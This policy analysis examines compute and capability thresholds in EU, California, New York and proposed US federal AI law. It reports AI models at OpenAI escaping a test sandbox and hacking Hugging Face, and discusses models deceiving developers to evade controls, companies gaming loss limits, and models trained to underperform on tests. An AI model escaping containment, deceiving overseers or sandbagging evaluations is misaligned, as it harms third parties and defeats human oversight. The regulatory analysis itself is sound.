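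The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the heavier than expected compliance burden to late standards and to national governments' delays in setting up their own authorities. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, says the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun.

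The standards bodies' delay is only weak evidence about how quickly the Commission could change one number in Article 51. They had a much bigger job, because they needed consensus among many companies and national organisations on difficult matters such as how to test an AI system for accuracy and bias. But the legislature's record weakens the argument that delegation is faster. The Parliament and the Council passed the Omnibus in about eight months, and used it to ban AI "nudification" apps as well as to postpone the high-risk duties. By the end of November 2026, the Commission had been discussing a new compute threshold for at least sixteen months.

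Standards for general-purpose models will take longer still. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write them. It directs providers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

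## California's 10^26 threshold and the models it missed

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself, but only the legislature can change California's, with advice from a state department's yearly report. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and comes from the federal Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released in 2026 were below the threshold.

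### The number in Executive Order 14110

President Biden based the order's reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations, a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, and a separate trigger for hardware. Companies had to report any computing cluster that was in a single data centre, had fast internal connections and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The government would therefore have known who could train a very large model before anyone did.

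The order directed the Commerce Department to replace these figures with its own and update them regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept 10^26 and required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model above 10^26 was probably Grok 3, which xAI released a month later.

### SB 1047 and its cost test

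In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for specific dangers and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Its first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models trained with fewer if the developer could reasonably expect them to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This second criterion was a form of effective compute, and it would have lowered the threshold automatically as algorithms improved. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the bill would have covered models trained with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by 2026. But developers would have had to predict a model's benchmark results before training it.

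Wiener dropped this clause during 2024 and added a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at the market price of cloud computing. Start-ups and universities, which can rarely spend that much on one model, could be fairly sure the bill did not apply to them.

The cost test also raised the compute threshold, and would have kept raising it as computing power became cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, $100 million would have bought about 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and 5.3 × 10^26 in 2028. Meanwhile, better algorithms would have reduced the compute needed for a given dangerous ability.

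SB 1047 would have let officials update the trigger. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation by January 2027, and every year after that, subject to a new board's approval. The agency would have had to consider, among other things, how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause serious harm.

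However, the agency could change only the compute figure. The $100 million condition was set in the statute and adjusted only for inflation. Lowering the compute figure to 10^25 would have covered almost no additional models, because a run of that size cost about $7 million. In practice, only raising the figure could have changed the bill's coverage much.

### The veto of September 2024

Eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did on 29 September 2024. *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*, a news report on what followed, says he found it too stringent and restrictive. In his veto message, Newsom also criticised the trigger, writing that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models. (The Lawrence Livermore laboratory had used the same phrase about computer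 export limits that ignored clusters.) He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and complained that the bill ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings.

Less than four months later, DeepSeek's release of R1 confirmed that the bill would have missed some important models. That gap is a good reason to add a second trigger, such as the European Commission's power to designate individual models, but it does little to justify leaving the largest models without any rules. His suggestion to consider where people use a model had the same weakness as the EU's 2021 draft, because a general-purpose model has no single use.

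Newsom asked a group of academics what to do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), advised lawmakers to make sure they could change what a threshold measures as well as its level.

### What SB 53 covers

On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

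This definition excludes the small, specialised models that had worried Newsom. A protein model trained only on biological sequences would probably fall outside it at any size, whereas the executive order covered such models above 10^23. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this might require another law.

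SB 53 counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, adds 2 × 10^25 of reasoning training before its first release, and adds another 2 × 10^25 for an improved version. The total rises from 9 × 10^25 at the first release, which is below the threshold, to 1.1 × 10^26 for the improved version, which is above it.

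The act does not mention synthetic data or the training of a teacher model. A prosecutor could argue that the compute used for them counts, since courts must interpret the act liberally and the act doesn't present its list of stages as complete. A company could reply that compute used to train one model is not compute used to train another. Customers' use of the finished model clearly does not count.

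A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a short report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments and any outside testing.

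Revenue can be a poor proxy for the ability to bear these costs. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train the world's largest model without having to produce a safety framework. The civil penalties, up to $1 million for each violation, also apply only to large frontier developers. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company that passes $500 million in February does not take on the heavier duties until the following January.

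Most of the duties apply only to a company's frontier models. A company with one model above 10^26 and five below it must report only on the one above. The act's whistleblower protections are broader, covering employees who assess serious risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, whatever its size. An employee could therefore have legal protection for warning the state about a model that the company has no duty to report on.

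### How an updating power became a yearly report

These two parts of the act differ because the bill changed. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee analysis described a version that let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" through regulations, so that the law could keep up with the technology. By September the sponsors had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. According to the later analysis (California Assembly, 2025), they had removed the Attorney General's updating power and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

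The legislature could have given this power to an agency other than the Attorney General, as SB 1047 did. The Attorney General also enforces the act, and it was reasonable to object that a prosecutor who can redefine whom a law covers has a lot of control over private companies.

The California Department of Technology must review the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend to the legislature whether to change them. The department cannot change them itself. The act lets the state's Office of Emergency Services write regulations, but only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's.

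The review's instructions tend to favour keeping a compute threshold. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does better than a capability test on all three. The department must also follow any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow, and take advice from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It is not required to consider whether models below the threshold have proved dangerous, although it could raise this when it assesses recent developments.

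The definition's stated aim is to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, this aim favours tracking the most advanced models over tracking a fixed level of danger.

The California Department of Technology said it would review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face took place the following month.

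### Hugging Face and the definition of an incident

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in late July 2026 two models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped from their sandbox, a closed-off test environment. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI made its own incident public, though no California rule required it to. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the attack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold.

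The relevant trigger was SB 53's separate one for reporting, the "critical safety incident", not the 10^26 threshold. Most versions of this trigger require severe harm. Stolen or altered model weights count only if they lead to death or injury, and the same is true when a developer loses control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A website break-in that hurts nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage meets none of these conditions.

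One version does not require any injury. A developer must report a frontier model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This version comes closest to covering an escape from a sandbox, but a model can break out through a software flaw without deceiving anybody, and a company can dispute how much one escape raised the risk of a catastrophe.

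A lower compute threshold would therefore have made no difference. Even if both of OpenAI's models had been well above 10^26, the company would have had a good argument that it had nothing to report.

Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, and SB 1047's incident reporting rule gives that view some support. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a covered model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An unprompted attack on another company would have fit that wording much more easily than SB 53's. SB 1047's advantage came from its definition of an incident, since it used the same compute figure as SB 53 and added a cost test.

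SB 53 does partly cover unreleased models. It requires large frontier developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials might eventually have learned about the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing from these summaries, but such reports are no substitute for prompt notice of an attack.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin notes that OpenAI had opposed the act and was the first major AI company to call for changes to it. The proposal would replace a trigger based on the size of the harm with one based on what the model does, which is more useful for early warning. It would still apply only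 to frontier models, so it would depend on the 10^26 threshold.

### The state's November report

Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, the Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts.

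*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training and development as well as at release. Companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

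The announcement does not propose a replacement for 10^26. Testing during training would address part of the problem that the July attack exposed, because the duty to test would begin before release. Standards for "all AI companies" would not depend on the compute threshold, but lawmakers would have to define "AI company". The same tests would hardly suit both OpenAI and a three-person firm that adapts an open model for dentists, so the legislature would still need to distinguish between them by compute, revenue, capability or something else.

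### Anthropic's compute disclosure

On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provided evidence that the 10^26 threshold was itself out of date. The paper is mainly about how AI companies might judge when to slow down, but in it Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capability.

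*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes post-training. SB 53 also counts post-training, so by the act's own method some of the most capable models in the world were probably not "frontier models". Newsom had warned about small models that might be dangerous, but in 2026 the threshold missed models it was meant to catch, since the legislature's findings refer to risks from "the very most advanced" systems.

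SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold or to notify the state of a critical safety incident involving one, though the act encourages companies to report such incidents. The immediate effect was probably small, because Anthropic already publishes detailed safety documents for its main models. But the legislature passed SB 53 because it found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent, and companies can stop reporting if no law requires it.

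Anthropic may still have been covered by SB 53 despite the disclosure. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, pointed out that "most" leaves open the possibility that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 would place no duties on Anthropic unless it had at least one such model, which would make it a frontier developer.

Kaplan gave no totals for individual models and did not set out a full method for counting compute. Without the totals, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have covered most of these models or hardly any. According to backslashN, the company said that many had used "considerably less" than 10^26, so lowering the threshold slightly might not bring many more of them under the rules. It is also unclear whether the figures include the compute used to train teacher models or generate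 synthetic data.

The disclosure also weakens one of the main arguments for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check them. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic pre-trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks several of them were probably below 10^26, which would make his estimate at least three times too high. He had assumed Anthropic trained them with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 16-bit ones, and on about twice as many chips as he now supposes. A cloud provider or an inspector with access to company records could make much more accurate estimates, but outside researchers, who have produced most of the published figures, cannot reliably tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 relied on such figures and may be too high for the same reason.

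BackslashN was more pessimistic, concluding that international agreements to monitor large computing clusters might miss dangerous training runs in smaller ones. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute it takes to produce the most dangerous abilities. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10^26. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 would barely cover a model of that ability, and one more improvement in efficiency would put such a model below the threshold.

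California could lower its threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for a federal law. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above that level by the end of 2026, about three times as many as above 10^26. The revenue test would limit the added burden in California, because it would still spare smaller companies the heavier duties.

The legislature could also extend the duties to every foundation model from a company that qualifies, which would undo one of the changes of September 2025. This would have covered all of Anthropic's 2026 models if at least one was above the threshold. It would also remove the need to measure each model separately. But a large company would have to document minor models that pose little risk, so the legislature would probably want to exempt models much less capable than the company's best.

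### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature tried to address distillation directly. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) that it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a company could not have escaped the law by training a huge model, keeping it private and releasing a small copy. This resembled Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal that a student model should take on its teacher's duties, although the $5 million minimum would have excluded more distilled models as computing became cheaper.

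Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Under the agreement, New York dropped its test of how much a developer had spent on compute and adopted California's test of $500 million in revenue.

Illinois has since followed with its own law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups the three states' laws together, as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

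The table compares the federal order, the two California bills and New York's original text.

| Rule | Compute trigger | Money test | Who could change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | State agency, with a board's approval (compute figure only) |
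| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Legislature, after a yearly report |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26, or distillation from such a model | Training cost above $100 million, or $5 million for distillation | Legislature |

Similar laws reduce costs for companies that operate in all three states, but they also make an outdated trigger harder to replace. If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25, a company might have to keep two lists of covered models. Each state also has a reason to wait for the others or for Congress to act.

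### The case for a narrow line

A narrow law may be the only kind that can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. California's record fits this pattern. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had an updating power and a duty of care, but signed SB 53 after it lost its updating power, its audits and its coverage of smaller models. A law that covers a few companies also gives the state experience it can use to write the next one.

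Singer and colleagues say the purpose of SB 53 is to inform later laws by producing evidence about risks, since lawmakers may lock in bad policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The act relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose how they do so, and it gives the state ways to check what they report. On this view, covering the few companies that know most about the risks is more important than covering every risky model.

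A fixed threshold also gives companies legal certainty. A company that plans a run of 10^26 operations knows in advance that it will have to publish a report, and it can budget for the work. If an agency could change the threshold during a months-long training run, the company might become subject to rules it had not prepared for. Legislators who lowered the threshold also could not be sure how many developers they were adding. Epoch AI notes that its counts increasingly understate the true number of models as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be publicly documented.

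These are good arguments for limiting the law to a few companies, but weaker ones for limiting it to models above 10^26 operations. The act is meant to gather evidence, and it gathers less when a leading company's newest models are exempt. Certainty also helps a company that wants to avoid the law, because it can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. A notice period would protect companies from sudden changes while still allowing the figure to move. For example, a new figure could apply only to training that begins at least six months later.

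### Whether yearly advice is fast enough

The review clause has one advantage over the EU's arrangement because it sets a deadline. California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January each year. Regular reviews seem to have sped up changes to American computer limits from 1999, but the Clinton administration could act on its own reviews. The department can only send a report to the legislature, which can ignore it.

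The process is also slow, even when everyone cooperates. If the department recommends a change by 1 January 2027, the legislature can debate a bill that spring and summer, and the governor can sign it in the autumn. Ordinary California statutes then take effect the following January. Comments submitted in May 2026 would therefore influence the law in January 2028, about nineteen months after the comment deadline. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 17-fold in that time, so a threshold that was right when proposed would be more than ten times too high when it took effect.

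The legislature can act faster with an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. It may be motivated to do so. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with legislators on the November recommendations in January. Hashim et al. think a law could pass early in the year.

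If so, the main cause will have been the attack on Hugging Face and the political alarm that followed. Newsom's order produced recommendations in about two months, while the scheduled review, which began collecting comments before the attack, had yet to report. A legislature can evidently move quickly after a public scare. Anthropic's disclosure is a harder test for the yearly review, because a threshold that quietly stops covering the best models causes no immediate harm. The department would need to notice the problem, explain it and persuade legislators to act before something went wrong. If only the number needed changing, an agency with limited authority to issue regulations would be quicker, especially if the law set a date for each decision.

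## The 2026 dispute in Washington over what to measure

While California was preparing its first yearly review, members of Congress and AI companies were drafting federal rules with their own triggers. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. At first the argument was over whether 10^25 operations was too low a threshold. In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on a measure other than compute, and his counterpart at Anthropic objected to relying on that measure alone.

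### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

Since June, Anthropic has proposed federal rules for large developers that start at 10^25 operations, the threshold the EU uses. A draft bill leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translated Anthropic's policy framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

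Under the draft's second trigger, the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the text. Critics on the other side complained that the bill covered too many models.

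The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements: published descriptions of models, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. These vary with the developer's size, so the bill uses a company-based trigger as well as singling out the most advanced models.

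Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years. Such a provision makes a badly chosen federal trigger more harmful, because states could not regulate the models it misses during that time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 216-fold in three years.

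According to a press release from Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), she and nine colleagues from both parties urged House leaders in September to act, citing the attack on Hugging Face. A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that committees approved that summer had reached the House floor.

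### Is 10^25 too low?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the Anthropic draft in October. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected on 30 November that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

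Anthropic replied that a higher threshold would miss powerful models. Four days after Sacks spoke, the company disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. For those models, the gap that Sacks described was less than tenfold, and a threshold near 10^27 would have missed all of them. Efficiency gains also support Anthropic's argument. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, 10^25 operations in late 2026 produce as much capability as 3.6 × 10^26 did in late 2024, which is more than any known model had used by that time. But a start-up would get that much capability only if its methods were as good as the leading companies'.

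Sacks's word "eventually" is better supported. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million in 2024, $3.6 million in 2026 and $1.9 million in 2028. Many start-ups with ordinary venture funding could afford that, so a compute threshold of 10^25 would not by itself keep them out for long.

If the rules apply only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, a five-person company is exempt no matter how much compute it uses. The dispute with Sacks is then about how large a developer must be for the rules to apply, and whether that threshold stays meaningful over time. A revenue threshold fixed in dollars loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years at 3% inflation. That is slow compared with the changes in compute, and Congress could prevent it by indexing the threshold to inflation. A size test doesn't cover a small company that builds a dangerous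 model cheaply.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of models. Liability makes a company pay for harm its product has caused, so it needs no compute threshold, but it gives officials no warning before the harm occurs.

### Pretraining loss and common limits

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of how well the company's models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) he argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

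The measure is pretraining loss. Before each token in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that did come at position *i*, the loss over *N* tokens is the average

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*p*ᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, which in this case is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. Pachocki's "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

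He thinks most surprising new abilities come from improvements in this kind of prediction. Based on recent trends, he expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

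Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer that crossed one of these limits would have to stop, whereas one that crosses the EU's 10^25 threshold can carry on. A mistaken limit could therefore halt a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

An important advantage of loss over compute is that a limit on loss does not need adjusting for efficiency. When a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of operations, the loss falls too. Developers can also forecast loss before training and measure it during training, which preserves the early warning that makes compute attractive. A limit on loss can cover unreleased models as well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, notes that Anthropic's published curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026.

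OpenAI's figures suggest how quickly companies might reach such a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to those figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the older rate and little more than a year at the newer one.

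These rates are uncertain. OpenAI tested only 13 models, using code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data, and acknowledges that the sample is small. Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is possible but unlikely.

### Kaplan's three objections

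Kaplan, who answered Pachocki for Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, collects the examples he gave. The scores come from Anthropic's own capability index, where a higher score is better.

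| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. If the companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

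Loss works even less well as a sole trigger over a longer period. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have barely registered the spread of reasoning models. It would have worked better in 2026, when OpenAI's pre-training began to improve quickly again, but nobody can be sure which stage of training will produce the next large gain.

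Kaplan also expects companies to game the figure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, summarises him as saying that a developer could change its training setup so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Companies usually have a reason to make their test results look better than they are, but a limit would give them a reason to make the results look worse. Ordinary safeguards, such as keeping the test secret so that nobody can train on it, do little against a company that wants a bad result.

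His last objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of a model learning to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another worry from Anthropic's response, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods and be ready to jump well past the limit once it was lifted.

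Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the published curves can be compared. Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If the first splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600, their average losses per token are 1.0 and about 0.81. Under a per-token limit of 0.9, only the second would have to stop.

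A standards body could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text. It would still have to choose the text, and replace it as programming languages and writing styles changed. Even then, the figure would not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan would add three measures: the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

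### A capability index

The scores in the table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues described earlier. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* identifies this method as item response theory, a technique examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams.

In its usual form, the theory assumes that a model's expected score *P* on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

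*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The constant *a* describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results. The formula fixes only the differences between models, so somebody has to choose a scale. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, and every other score is set relative to those two.

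A capability index measures what a model can do after all its training, and a threshold set on it doesn't need lowering when algorithms improve. It would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, as a regulator would want. Like any capability test, though, it can't be used until the model exists.

The scores are also too imprecise for a precise legal threshold. In data through December 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. A threshold of 150 would have covered only GPT-5 Pro, although each score had a margin of error of more than two points either way. Scores also differ between versions of the index. Anthropic gives o3 a score of 149 and Epoch AI gives it 146.8, so a threshold of 148 would cover o3 only on Anthropic's version. A statute would also have to specify how much reasoning a model is allowed, as several of Epoch AI's entries do.

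Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. On a test with *D* = 140 and, for illustration, *a* = 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one at 150 about 88%, one at 160 about 98% and one at 170 nearly 100%. The last two models differ as much in capability as the first two, but their scores are less than two percentage points apart, so a few wrongly marked questions could hide the difference. Once a test is saturated in this way, the index can distinguish between the strongest models only if its maintainers add harder tests.

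Adding tests to the index changes its estimates for old models, so a model could come under the law, or drop out of it, long after its developer had finished work on it. Congress could avoid this by naming a fixed edition of the index, but that edition would saturate. If Congress instead named whatever edition was current, a private research group would in effect rewrite the statute whenever it chose a new benchmark.

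A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could train its model to do badly on the tests, or submit it without the tools and long reasoning that its customers use. Keeping the tests secret would make it harder to train a model to do badly on them. Anthropic's version mixes internal and public benchmarks, so rivals would find it harder to prepare for, but outsiders cannot fully reproduce it.

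A fixed score threshold also covers more models every year. In Epoch AI's data, one model had reached 150 by August 2025, and six had by the end of December. The best score in December 2024 was o1's 142.3, and at least four open-weight models passed it within a year. An index removes the need to adjust for efficiency, but Congress would still have to decide whether a model as capable as last year's best should stay under the rules.

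### Rules for companies instead of models

A law can avoid most of these measurements by regulating the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. They argued that rules should apply to a large developer as a whole, and suggested its spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Many of the risks arise from how a company behaves, including how it protects its secrets and uses models it has not released, so they do not start when a particular model passes a set number of operations.

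A company-based trigger would have covered Anthropic's 2026 models regardless of how much compute they used. Auditors have also been checking company accounts for a long time, while nobody outside a laboratory has much experience checking its training compute totals.

A test based on research spending would catch well-funded start-ups without sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses, but revenue is easier to check. Company accounts normally report research spending as one figure, without separating out AI, so a retailer with a large engineering department might meet the test without building anything dangerous. Congress would have to define AI research, and companies would have a reason to label AI research costs as something else.

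Developers could also reduce the spending that counts toward the trigger by moving research into a separate company, or by giving a cloud provider shares in return for computing. A statute can counter this by adding together affiliates' spending, as SB 53 does with revenue, and by valuing the computing at market prices.

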